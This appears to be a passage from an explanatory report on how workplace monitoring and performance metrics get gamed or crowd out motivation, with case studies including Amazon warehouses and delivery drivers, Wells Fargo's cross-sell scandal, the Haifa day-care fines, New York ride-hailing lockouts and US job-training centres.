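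The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and damaged tendons, by 19.1%. Movements would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate appears to assume that risk is proportional to the number of movements. In the same study, the team also calculated that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 items would lower the risk by only about 3% or 4%. The two estimates may cover different injuries, but they differ enough that 19.1% looks optimistic.

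To enforce the limit, the team proposed software that would stop assigning work to pickers who were going too fast and tell them to take a break. Amazon tried a version and says the trial showed the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in the Washington case said the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The team had also planned the trial mainly to look for disruption to operations, and had warned that it would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt the software, but it provides almost no evidence about whether fewer movements would protect pickers' backs.

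Some warehouse injuries come from cutting corners. Amazon's training videos teach workers to bend their knees and lift carefully, but one employee told the committee that nobody could lift that way and still make the rate. Truck drivers cut corners in a similar way when they speed to make up for time lost by logging their hours honestly. An employer who wanted to stop unsafe lifting could monitor how people lift, just as a carrier can monitor a truck's speed.

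A picker who bends her knees correctly 2,398 times is doing the job properly, and an audit of her scans would find nothing wrong. Her strain comes from doing exactly the work the target requires, so even a metric that was impossible to fake would not protect her. To reduce the strain, her employer would have to change the target or the job.

Amazon tested one such change at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021 by moving pickers to a different task for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders among them fell by half. Their average pick rate first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but ended the trial higher than it started. A few months at one site is too little to rely on, since a handful of injuries could change the result. If the result held up elsewhere, though, Amazon could make the job safer with almost no lasting loss of speed.

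## Experiments on monitoring, pay and motivation

Suppose a packer on a flat wage checks 60 of every 100 parcels for damage, though nobody counts the checks. Her employer then adds a bonus for each parcel packed, and she checks only 30 because time spent checking now reduces her pay. This is the multitask problem, and she should go back to 60 if the employer drops the bonus. But the bonus may also have convinced her that careful packing doesn't matter, since the company didn't pay extra for it. In that case, she may check only 40 after the bonus ends. This lasting loss is *crowding out*, a fall in a person's own motivation caused by outside rewards, penalties or monitoring.

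Crowding out differs from gaming because the packer doesn't manipulate her count. An auditor would find every parcel she claimed, yet the count has become a worse guide to what the employer wants. While the bonus lasts, crowding out looks just like the multitask problem. Removing the incentive, as the best-known experiment on the subject did, can help distinguish the two.

### Fining parents who come late

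Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract set no penalty for lateness. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In week 17, these six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

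The averages below come from the weekly counts in the paper.

| Period | Late pickups per week, centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. In one, known as crowding out, parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once the centre charged for waiting, they saw it as a service they could buy, and went on seeing it that way when the price fell to zero.

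The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected the centre to do, without changing their conscience. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and thought the centre might expel their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. A warehouse that publishes a mild scale of penalties for slow work could have the same effect on pickers who had imagined something worse.

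Another experiment by the same researchers fits crowding out better. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and promised some of them a small extra payment for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. Fear of an unknown penalty does not obviously explain this result.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care data. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. The researchers then ran a follow-up in ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, report that lateness again rose under the fine, and rose further after the fine was removed. This time they had data on each family,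 and the families who were late most often at the start increased their lateness most. The follow-up makes a recording error less likely, but the same two people ran both studies.

In 2019, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, reported the opposite. The researchers described the day-care situation to people recruited online. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral concerns did not shift as the crowding-out explanation predicts. However, people may be poor judges of how they would respond to a real fine.

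The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who picked up their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

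A parent in Asnières therefore could not conclude that a small fee was the worst that could happen, and the town kept telling parents that lateness was wrong. Either difference could explain why the fine worked there, so the French result doesn't settle the argument about Haifa. The French study also had no comparison group, and lateness was much rarer there to begin with, at about one pickup in 160, compared with roughly one in 20 in the Haifa centres. Together the studies show that a small penalty can backfire, but they are weak evidence that it usually does.

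### Requiring a minimum

Crowding out is easier to isolate in a laboratory, where the rules can ensure that a penalty reveals no new information. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave 120 points to one player, the worker. For each point the worker gave up, a second player, the employer, received two. The employer could leave the choice entirely to the worker or require the worker to give up a minimum number of points.

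Workers gave an average of 17.5 points when the employer imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when the employer did not. The minimum made the most selfish workers give more but led many others to give less. Falk and Kosfeld think these others gave less because they felt distrusted.

Suppose six workers in ten would give 30 points if trusted and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 18. If a minimum of 10 leads everyone to give exactly 10, the average falls by 8 points and the employer loses 16 points per worker. If only two in ten were generous, the average without the minimum would be 6, and the employer would gain 8 points per worker from imposing it. Whether the minimum benefits the employer can therefore depend on the share of generous workers, even if it offends them equally in both cases.

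Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but not always at the same size. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 students, and mostly found hidden costs too small to outweigh the benefits of control. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did no harm when both players had agreed to it. In another experiment, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. These results fit the experience in Asnières, where parents had helped to design the fine, and suggest that workers may accept a target more willingly if they have had a say in it.

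### Curtains around an assembly line

Monitoring can also do harm without reducing workers' motivation. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese mobile-phone factory with 14,000 workers, where managers could see across the whole floor. He first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

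Colleagues soon taught the students faster ways to do their tasks, and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near. One student estimated that a trick for applying barcode stickers made the work at least four times faster. Production lines also had more workers than the rules allowed, and the extra ones went to a rest area during inspections. Lookouts warned of approaching visitors, whom everyone could recognise from a distance by the colour of their hats. Output dropped while managers watched, because workers went back to the slower official method.

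Donald Roy's machinists hid their speed because they feared a cut in their piece rate. The workers in this study earned a flat wage per shift, so they had no piece rate to protect or bonus to earn. They told the students that explaining a better method to managers took too much time and that using it could get them into trouble.

Bernstein had planned an experiment that would make the lines even more visible, but an operator remarked that her line would be far more productive with curtains all around it, so he tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two lines, each with a day and a night shift, and left the other 28 line-shifts unchanged. The chosen lines worked behind curtains for the next five months.

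| Good units per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Four line-shifts with curtains | 216 | 240 |
| 28 line-shifts without | 219 | 218 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or 11%. The excitement of taking part in an experiment seems an unlikely explanation, because output rose even more on the night shift, which believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. The small number of lines is a bigger weakness. Bernstein's most cautious estimate is a gain of 21 units an hour, with a margin of error from about 2 to 40. The curtains fairly certainly raised output, but the gain might not be 11% in another factory.

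The workers attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to three changes. They could fix temporary problems in their own way, try new methods before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or the need to hide. On one line, a supporter (a junior supervisor) had workers copy down the English error messages that kept stopping their computers. A manager translated them, and the workers could then solve many of the problems without waiting for an engineer. Workers seem to have still wanted to do good work while they were monitored, but monitoring had mainly stopped them from acting on that wish.

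The curtains hid only how people worked. Computers counted the units from every line throughout, and analysts noticed the improvement within about a month, so the experiment is not a case against measuring output. Each line also had a whiteboard for hourly production. On one student's line, the person who filled it in always wrote 240, apparently without checking the computer. Workers explained that managers came over to complain whenever an hour fell short, even if the line met its target for the day.

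After the curtains went up, the workers moved the whiteboard outside and kept smoothing its figures because that number brought them trouble. Inside, they set up screens with the true count so they could decide when to speed up.

### Surveillance by software and by people

The managers in Bernstein's factory watched workers in person, whereas in algorithmic management software does much of the monitoring. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) examine the idea that people mind tracking less when they believe no human is looking, so that a worker may prefer having a program count her mistakes to having a supervisor see them.

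Schlund and Zitek (2024) found that people responded less favourably to software. In two of their four experiments, people came up with ideas while believing that either a person or an AI system was monitoring and evaluating them. Those who thought it was AI produced fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and those who imagined algorithmic monitoring felt less autonomous and were more inclined to resist. The difference shrank when the software was meant to help them improve rather than judge them.

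The two findings may be compatible, because workers are not embarrassed by a program that only gives them feedback, but they cannot explain themselves to one that judges them. The picker whose conveyor jams would probably rather have a supervisor who can see the jam. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) similarly argues that online freelancers' response to surveillance depends on how far the software strips their actions of context. Its evidence comes from a survey, though, and studies that use imagined call centres are not much closer to a real job.

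### When counting helps

Real-time counts can also make work more enjoyable. *A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) studied a garment factory that introduced electronic devices to count each worker's finished items. Workers on simple tasks became more productive, while those on complex tasks became less productive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* explains that workers on simple tasks made a private game of beating their own counts, although the company neither rewarded success nor punished failure. One worker on the trouser line said "the machine helped me realize my potential".

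Workers with more skilled tasks thought the count was a poor measure of what they did, and it discouraged them. This looks more like crowding out, caused here by a number alone, than the multitask problem, because no bonus was drawing their effort away from anything. Ridgway had suspected in 1956 that even a measure meant only for information would change how people saw their jobs. The results from the garment factory suggest that whether the change is good depends on how much of the job the number measures.

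This may be why frequent monitoring can go with good work in some call centres. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that employees scored higher on call quality when they were assessed more often. A quality score covers more of an agent's job than call length does. Bhave's data do not rule out that better-run teams also assess their staff more often.

Monitoring has worked best where the employer wants something simple that is hard to fake. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied small schools in rural India where teachers were often absent. In randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a tamper-proof camera that recorded the time, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days attended. Absence fell by 21 percentage points, to half the rate in the other schools.

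Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, so attendance remained a useful proxy for teaching even when pay depended on it, although teachers could have turned up for the photographs and then taught badly. The cameras and the pay were introduced together, so the photographs alone might have achieved less.

### The average effect of electronic monitoring

An early meta-analysis by Carroll (2006), which pooled the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, found that more electronic monitoring went with better performance, but it considered monitoring as a way to give workers feedback. Later reviews covered a wider range of uses and were less encouraging. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found practically no relation between monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, with correlations of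 around 0.1. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between workers.

Monitoring was also associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slacking. Resentful workers may be taking revenge, or employers may install monitoring where they already have a problem.

Ravid and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and they found that it raised stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. The two reviews drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

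The average effect of monitoring could be near zero because its effects in different jobs cancel out. If it raises output by 8% in simple jobs and lowers it by 8% in complex ones, a review with equal numbers of each will find no average effect, and an employer who relies on that average will be wrong about both. The stress is harder to dismiss, because Ravid and colleagues found it across different kinds of monitoring. An employer who expects no gain in performance would therefore need another reason to monitor, such as safety or preventing theft.

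### What short experiments miss

Many experiments on monitoring last an hour or less, which may be too short for people to adapt. In Haifa, the day-care centres that introduced a fine for late pickups averaged 6.5 of them in the first week, fewer than before. Lateness also fell that week at the centres without a fine, so a study that ended then would have found no sign that the fine backfired. Parents seem to have tested the new rule gradually over three or four weeks. Workers may need even longer to find a metric's weak points and teach them to one another.

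Participants also have little to lose. A student who resents a minimum can give up only the required 10 points and keep the other 110, but a picker who needs the job to pay her rent can't respond that way. She may instead keep her rate above the target but stop mentioning damaged shelves or helping new recruits. Workers who depend on their jobs could therefore look more compliant than students even if they resent the monitoring just as much, and the loss could fall on work that nobody records.

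People who dislike monitoring can also quit or never apply. The workers who remain may tolerate it better than a random group of students, so performance could hold steady in a monitored workplace even as the employer loses experienced staff. A laboratory experiment that assigns people to an hour of monitoring cannot detect this, and neither can a survey of those who stayed.

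## Gaming by managers, contractors and firms

In a company, the supervisor who checks a picker's rate often has a score of his own, such as his team's average, and his manager's score may combine several teams. Both are judged on a summary of the results below them, and both have some control over how that summary is produced. By contrast, participants in an experiment usually answer only to the researcher who sets the rules and reads the results.

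A supervisor can raise his team's average by helping people work better. He can also log a slow picker's hours as training, tell the team to leave heavy items for the next shift, or not question a rate that looks too good. His own manager can leave a struggling team out of the monthly figures. If three layers each inflate the number by 5%, the final figure is about 16% too high.

Managers also have less reason than owners to stop workers from gaming metrics. In the model of the claims clerk, the insurer gains nothing from faked claims, so when faking is easy (*k* = 0.25) it sets a low bonus of 0.2. If a manager sets the bonus instead, and her superiors credit her with the clerk's whole score, including the fake part, her best choice in the same model is a bonus of 1. The clerk then does one unit of real work and four of gaming, at a total cost of 2.5 for work worth 1. This can happen even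 if the manager fakes nothing herself and doesn't know how the clerk does it.

### Wells Fargo's cross-sell number

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, regularly told investors how many of its products the average retail household had. It called this number the cross-sell metric and presented it as a sign of future revenue. In its annual report for 2014, the bank put the average at 6.17 products and said customers used them.

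*Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors, explains that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, and her head of finance were responsible for the yearly sales goals. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans" because only half the regions could be expected to meet them. Regular reports ranked managers by their sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

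Some bankers opened accounts without asking the customer, or forged signatures. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. The bank tried to check quality by tracking the funding rate, the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. Bankers got around this by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one, a practice they called simulated funding. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that might have been funded this way. The bank also surveyed customers, so some employees entered false phone numbers to keep it from reaching anyone who might complain.

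Managers also exploited the quality check, treating a standard meant to prevent empty accounts as permission to leave up to one in eight empty. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, but warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

Gaming in one year also made the next year's goals harder to reach honestly. The *Complaint* (2020) by the SEC, the American securities regulator, accuses Tolstedt of misleading investors. It alleges that the bank based each year's goals on sales that included the fakes. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, 100 of them fake, and the bank asks for 8% more the next year. Even if honest sales grow by 8%, from 900 to 972, the branch will need 108 fakes to reach its new goal of 1,080.

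Executives could decide how long an unused product stayed in the count. According to the complaint, an unused debit card could stay for up to four years, and the division sometimes delayed removing unused accounts to soften the effect on the published figure. In late 2015 Tolstedt's staff calculated a version that counted only active products and got 5.17, compared with the published 6.13. The new version also defined households differently, which by itself would have raised the figure, so excluding idle products must have lowered it by more than the 0.96 difference. An idle product isn't necessarily fraudulent, since many people own a card they never use, but the bank had told investors that customers used these products.

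When the SEC asked in December 2014 how the bank calculated the metric, the bank again referred to products "used", in a reply that Tolstedt's staff helped draft. The team planned to present the active figure to investors in May 2016. It first removed the word "inactive" from its drafts because it feared that investors would connect the word with the sales scandal, and then it dropped the new metric.

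### What Wells Fargo's leaders knew

Wells Fargo admitted that the top managers of its retail division knew about the gaming as early as 2002, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, Tolstedt wrote that a bank that rewards its staff for daily sales alone is "asking for trouble".

The people above Tolstedt knew less of this. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the division fired about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, he took it as evidence that nearly everyone behaved well. But the 1% included only people who had been caught. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination* reports that in 2014 the bank investigated at most one in 2,000 of the employees whose activity raised a red flag. In May 2015 Tolstedt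 told a board committee about roughly 230 dismissals from one review but left out the overall total of more than 1,000 a year. That month she also helped prepare a memo for a federal bank regulator that omitted the dismissal figures. In 2023 she agreed to plead guilty to obstructing the regulator's examination.

The Los Angeles Times made the scandal public in a December 2013 article, for which it interviewed 35 current and former employees. Sales dropped immediately, and Tolstedt's staff told her that part of the drop came from fewer low-quality accounts. Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015, and the bank settled with the city and two federal agencies in September 2016.

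Customers paid improper fees, and some had their credit ratings damaged. Wells Fargo fired more than 5,300 employees. Tolstedt sold over $11.8 million of her shares in November 2014, while the bank was still using the inflated metric. She later forfeited much larger stock awards and paid a $17 million penalty. The bank abolished its product sales goals, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion. The Federal Reserve lifted a cap on the bank's assets in 2025 and ended its enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

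### A safety score for part of a shift

Employees of small contractors drive most of Amazon's delivery vans. Amazon required these drivers to stay logged in to Mentor, a phone app, throughout their routes. The app tracks speeding, braking, cornering and phone use and produces a score from 100 to 850. Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas* explains that Amazon paid contractors for each package, plus a bonus if their drivers averaged above 800. Contractors therefore wanted their drivers to drive carefully while the app was on and fast the rest of the time.

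Drivers in five states told Vice that their bosses had ordered them to log off, switch to airplane mode or turn off their phones partway through a shift. In a group chat in May 2020, a dispatcher near Atlanta told drivers on ten-hour shifts to log in "for at least 2 hours no more no less". If a driver would score 820 in two careful hours and 650 in the other eight, her average for the shift would be 684, but Amazon would see 820 if she logged in only for the careful hours. The contractor can raise the score by choosing which hours to measure, without falsifying any readings.

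The contractor gained the bonus and faster deliveries, while drivers and other people on the road bore the added risk. Some drivers also gained, because Amazon tied their bonuses to the score too. They complained that the app recorded a jostled phone as distracted driving. Two drivers said their companies had also told them not to report van faults in the app, because Amazon would take a faulty van off the road. When one of them texted his manager about a broken turn signal, the manager told him not to enter it.

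Amazon called the practice unacceptable and said that more than 90% of drivers finished early while following every safety procedure. Even if that is accurate, a contractor could have been pushing the remaining drivers, or asking drivers to finish a ten-hour route in seven hours, as a driver in Michigan described. Amazon could presumably have found the trick by comparing time logged in with time on the road, but Vice does not establish whether it did.

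After Vice asked for comment, at least one delivery station raised drivers' pay and stopped using driving scores for bonuses. Amazon was already installing cameras in its vans that it said record "100% of the time" (Fortune, 2023). Continuous recording makes it harder to choose which hours are monitored, but drivers still have the same amount of time to deliver their packages.

### The New York lockouts

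In New York, ride-hailing companies gamed a metric that the city had set for them. The Taxi and Limousine Commission requires them to pay drivers a minimum for each trip. The formula combines a rate per mile, a rate per minute and a utilization rate, the share of drivers' working time spent with passengers (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2025). Companies owe less per trip when drivers spend less time waiting. The rule was meant to cover unpaid waiting and, when it began, to guarantee drivers about $17.22 an hour after expenses.

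A company can exploit this by locking drivers out of the app while they are idle. Suppose, to simplify, that the city wants drivers to earn $30 an hour before expenses. A driver is available for ten hours and has passengers for five, so her utilization rate is 50% and the company must pay $60 for each hour with a passenger. If the company locks her out for two of her idle hours, it records five hours with passengers out of eight, or 62.5%. When the city next updates the formula using rates like hers, the required pay falls to $48. She then earns $240 instead of $300 for the same ten hours of driving and waiting.

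In May 2024, Uber began locking drivers out during quiet periods (Bloomberg News, *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay*, 2024), and Lyft soon did the same. Some drivers said their earnings had fallen by as much as half. One told the Press Herald that he used to take home $300 to $400 a shift but now made between $170 and a little over $200. Uber replied that its drivers had earned more overall that summer than the summer before, which could be true even if many drivers earned less.

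New York City's comptroller, its chief financial officer, asked the commission for its monthly data because of reports that the companies were inflating utilization before the 2024 review. The comptroller warned that this could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year. That is about $12,000 for each of the roughly 84,000 drivers, so a loss of that size would require a large change in the official rate.

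Unlike the managers at Wells Fargo, the companies did not hide what they were doing. They blamed the rule, and amNewYork quotes a Lyft spokesperson saying that the utilization requirement directly caused the lockouts. The commission's head, David Do, accused the companies of exploiting loopholes but defended the formula, pointing out that drivers' pay could fall by more than 40% if they were paid only for time on trips.

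A company can also raise utilization by signing up only as many drivers as it has work for. Uber froze new sign-ups in April 2023, largely because of the pay rule. With fewer drivers sharing the trips, each one actually waits less. A lockout produces a similar rise in the official rate by leaving some of the waiting time uncounted.

The companies agreed in 2024 to reduce lockouts. In 2025 the commission adopted rules limiting when the companies can lock drivers out. It also changed the pay formula, which gave drivers a 5% raise, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working*.

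### First aid and recordable injuries

Federal rules require employers to record a workplace injury if it leads to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid, among other criteria. The rules define first aid as 14 specific measures, such as ice and non-prescription painkillers. Whether an employer must record an injury can therefore depend on the treatment the worker receives, and Amazon runs first-aid centres in its warehouses.

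The Senate HELP Committee's majority staff allege that these centres kept injured workers away from outside doctors, which lowered Amazon's recorded injuries. Several safety employees told the committee's staff about pressure to do this. One said they "were supposed to do everything in our power" to prevent a doctor's visit and a recordable injury. A 2022 company slide appears to recommend limiting injured workers' light duty to the day of the injury, because a restriction that ends that day does not make the injury recordable.

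Amazon denies using the centres to delay treatment or hide injuries. It says the centres provide only first aid, that employees may see an outside doctor at any time, and that federal inspectors found only small clerical errors. It also objects that the committee's staff spoke to only 135 people out of a workforce of more than 800,000. How the staff found these people matters more than how few there were, because people with a grievance are more likely to come forward. The safety employees' accounts deserve more weight than most because these employees described instructions they had received themselves, but their accounts cannot establish how widespread the practice was.

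Inspection records provide some independent evidence. Inspectors found that Amazon had failed to record 11 injuries from a period of about six weeks at a warehouse in New York state. Since 2022, regulators have cited at least 20 Amazon facilities for breaking record-keeping rules. The citations alone do not show whether the errors were deliberate. Honest mistakes would include recording some injuries needlessly as well as missing others, but inspectors have little reason to issue citations for needless entries.

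An Amazon warehouse in Texas listed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. A low share doesn't necessarily mean underreporting, because Amazon logs even minor cuts internally. Inspectors were suspicious because the warehouse's official injury rate was much lower than at comparable sites, and more than half of the injured workers had visited the first-aid centre at least twice. Federal guidance treats repeated visits for the same injury as medical care, even if each visit involves only ice.

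A 2020 report from Amazon's Project Soteria plotted total and recordable injuries on the same chart, so the company's leaders had access to both counts. That does not show that they knew of any improper recording. The allegations are still in dispute. If they are right, site managers and the company gained better safety figures, while workers waited longer for treatment.

If Amazon under-recorded injuries, its reported injury rate would be too low, but that would not necessarily explain why the rate fell. For under-recording to account for the whole 28% drop between 2019 and 2023, the share of qualifying injuries Amazon recorded would have had to fall from, say, 80% to about 58%. Nobody has shown a change that large. Amazon also reports that injuries leading to time off fell by 75% over the same period. Some of that drop could come from giving injured workers light duty instead of sending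 them home. Researchers could check Amazon's records against workers' compensation claims and outside medical bills.

### Telling a worker's choice from a manager's

Records of individual workers can make a decision by a manager or firm look like the worker's own. A New York driver whom Uber has locked out may appear in the data to have chosen to go offline during a quiet hour, as a courier might to protect her acceptance rate. A driver who logs out of Mentor after two hours appears to be avoiding monitoring, even if her supervisor told her to log out.

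Disciplinary records have a similar bias. Anyone who counted only dismissals at Wells Fargo would conclude that the problem lay almost entirely in the branches. The bank's lawyers reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had been fired or had resigned over sales misconduct. Junior staff often said that branch managers had directed the misconduct. Branch managers rarely said that anyone had explicitly told them to take part, and only nine files included an allegation that a district manager had done so. Instructions may have become vaguer higher up. One employee recalled that everyone understood what a manager meant by saying late in the day that the branch still needed accounts. People under investigation have a reason to blame their boss, and the lawyers did not choose the files at random.

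Changes in management offer some evidence on whether bankers gamed the metrics on their own initiative or because of their managers. Shelley Freeman, whom witnesses described as an aggressive sales manager, ran the Los Angeles region until 2009. The region's funding rate was below the bank's average until then and above it afterwards, even when accounts with possible simulated funding were removed. Freeman moved to Florida, where the rate had fallen to about 71% by September 2012, compared with 77% for the whole bank. If bankers had been gaming purely on their own initiative, there would be less reason for the quality of their sales to change when their manager did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two regions differed in other ways and Freeman's successor in Los Angeles was also known for applying pressure.

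Company records can also agree with one another because they contain the same false data. A researcher who compared bankers' sales with the cross-sell metric would have found that branches with more sales also had more products per household, but both figures included the fake accounts. To learn whether the sales were worth anything, she would have needed data on what customers did with the accounts, which Tolstedt's division had but did not publish.

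## Which metrics degrade, and by which mechanism

Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued in *The Performance Paradox* (1994) that performance measures tend to become less informative with use, because scores converge until they no longer separate good performers from bad. People get better at the work or learn to look better, low scorers leave, and managers may hide differences that embarrass them. Organisations then add new measures, which often correlate only weakly with the old ones.

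Customer ratings crowded near five stars fit this description, as do the English ambulance trusts, most of which eventually met the eight-minute target. But a metric that stops distinguishing performers is not always a Goodhart effect. If every trust had become fast, the target would have stopped distinguishing them because it had worked. Determining whether a metric succeeded or was corrupted takes years of data on it and a separate measure of the goal. American job-training centres are one of the few cases with both.

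### Two decades of scoring job-training centres

From 1982 the Job Training Partnership Act funded more than 620 local centres to train poor job seekers. The goal was to raise their earnings permanently, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe what trainees would have earned without the training. An experiment in which 16 centres turned away some accepted applicants at random took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor needed a quicker measure, so it counted the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their standard got a larger budget.

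Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that centres under an earlier programme chose when to close a case, and some kept people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them. The department therefore set a limit of 90 days after the last training. Centres then immediately closed the cases of people with jobs, and closed every other case on the day the person found work or on day 90, whichever came first. In a chapter of Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the recorded employment rate by 11.3 percentage points. The rate was 58.3%, but would have been 47.0% if centres had reported on the day training ended.

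Centres also chose which year's results their jobless cases would count in. Suppose a centre has a standard of 64%, has closed 100 cases this year, and has ten jobless people whose cases it can close now or early next year. If 72 of the 100 had jobs, it can close all ten cases and still pass. If 66 had jobs, it can close only three. If 60 had jobs, it has already failed, so it closes all ten to keep them out of next year's results. Courty and Marschke found that, near the end of the year, centres closed jobless cases sooner when they were doing either very well or very badly, which is hard to explain as concern for the trainees.

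The centres that did this most raised trainees' earnings least, which suggests it wasn't just harmless bookkeeping, though badly run centres might do both. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people trained in June gained less, which is better evidence of harm.

In 1990 the department began measuring employment three months after a case closed, partly because auditors thought the old measure favoured quick placements over teaching skills. When Courty and Marschke later surveyed centres by telephone, nine of the 11 managers who answered a question about follow-up said caseworkers now followed trainees until the new measurement date. One centre called trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres offered childcare or clothing allowances, which may have helped trainees keep their jobs, but every manager said contact stopped after the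 third month.

The department also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed, which it blamed for discouraging long courses. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training. According to Heckman and colleagues, this raised earnings less than other kinds of training, so the cost measure had apparently been doing some good.

Some of these measures were poor from the start. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, found that short-run results predicted trainees' long-run gains poorly and that some were negatively correlated with them. If a measure never tracked the goal, its failure is not a case of degradation.

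### Testing whether the link has weakened

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, test for a Goodhart effect by comparing how closely a metric is associated with the goal before and after the metric starts to count. They found some evidence of distortion in the 1990 job-training measures, though Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, call that evidence weak.

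Sloof and van Praag ran the test on Economic Value Added, a measure of profit minus the cost of capital. Many American companies based executives' bonuses on it in the 1990s. The goal was shareholders' return relative to that of other companies. The table gives the average correlation between changes in the measure and that relative return, for up to eight years before and after companies adopted the measure.

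| Companies compared | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Others, before | Others, after | Extra fall among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 pairs matched by industry and size | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 31 pairs matched by earlier correlation | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Companies tended to adopt the measure when it had recently tracked their returns well, so some of the fall was regression to the mean. Matching adopters with companies that had an equally high correlation halves the estimate. With ten years on each side instead of eight, the extra fall is only 0.09 and could easily be due to chance. The measure was also a weak proxy to begin with, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in returns.

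Sloof and van Praag also conclude that some executives acted against their companies' interests. This conclusion is less convincing because it depends on a second statistic, the covariance, which changed mostly through a rise among the comparison companies.

The test can also miss wasteful gaming that everyone does equally, such as every training centre adding 11 points to its employment rate.

### The cases side by side

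The table sorts the main cases by what is known about each. The timing column is the least reliable because it often reflects when somebody looked rather than when the metric degraded.

| Metric | Stakes | Who recorded it | What changed | When degradation was visible | Effect on the goal | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists' piece counts | Pay, feared price cuts | Operators | Nothing during Roy's stay | Already present | Lost output | Fits badly |
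| Trainees' employment rate | Centres' budgets | Training centres | Limit of 90 days, then later measurement | By the late 1980s | Smaller earnings gains where gaming was heaviest | Adversarial |
| Economic Value Added | Executives' bonuses | Companies | Bonuses began to depend on it | Within eight years | Weaker link to shareholder returns | Regressional, probably adversarial |
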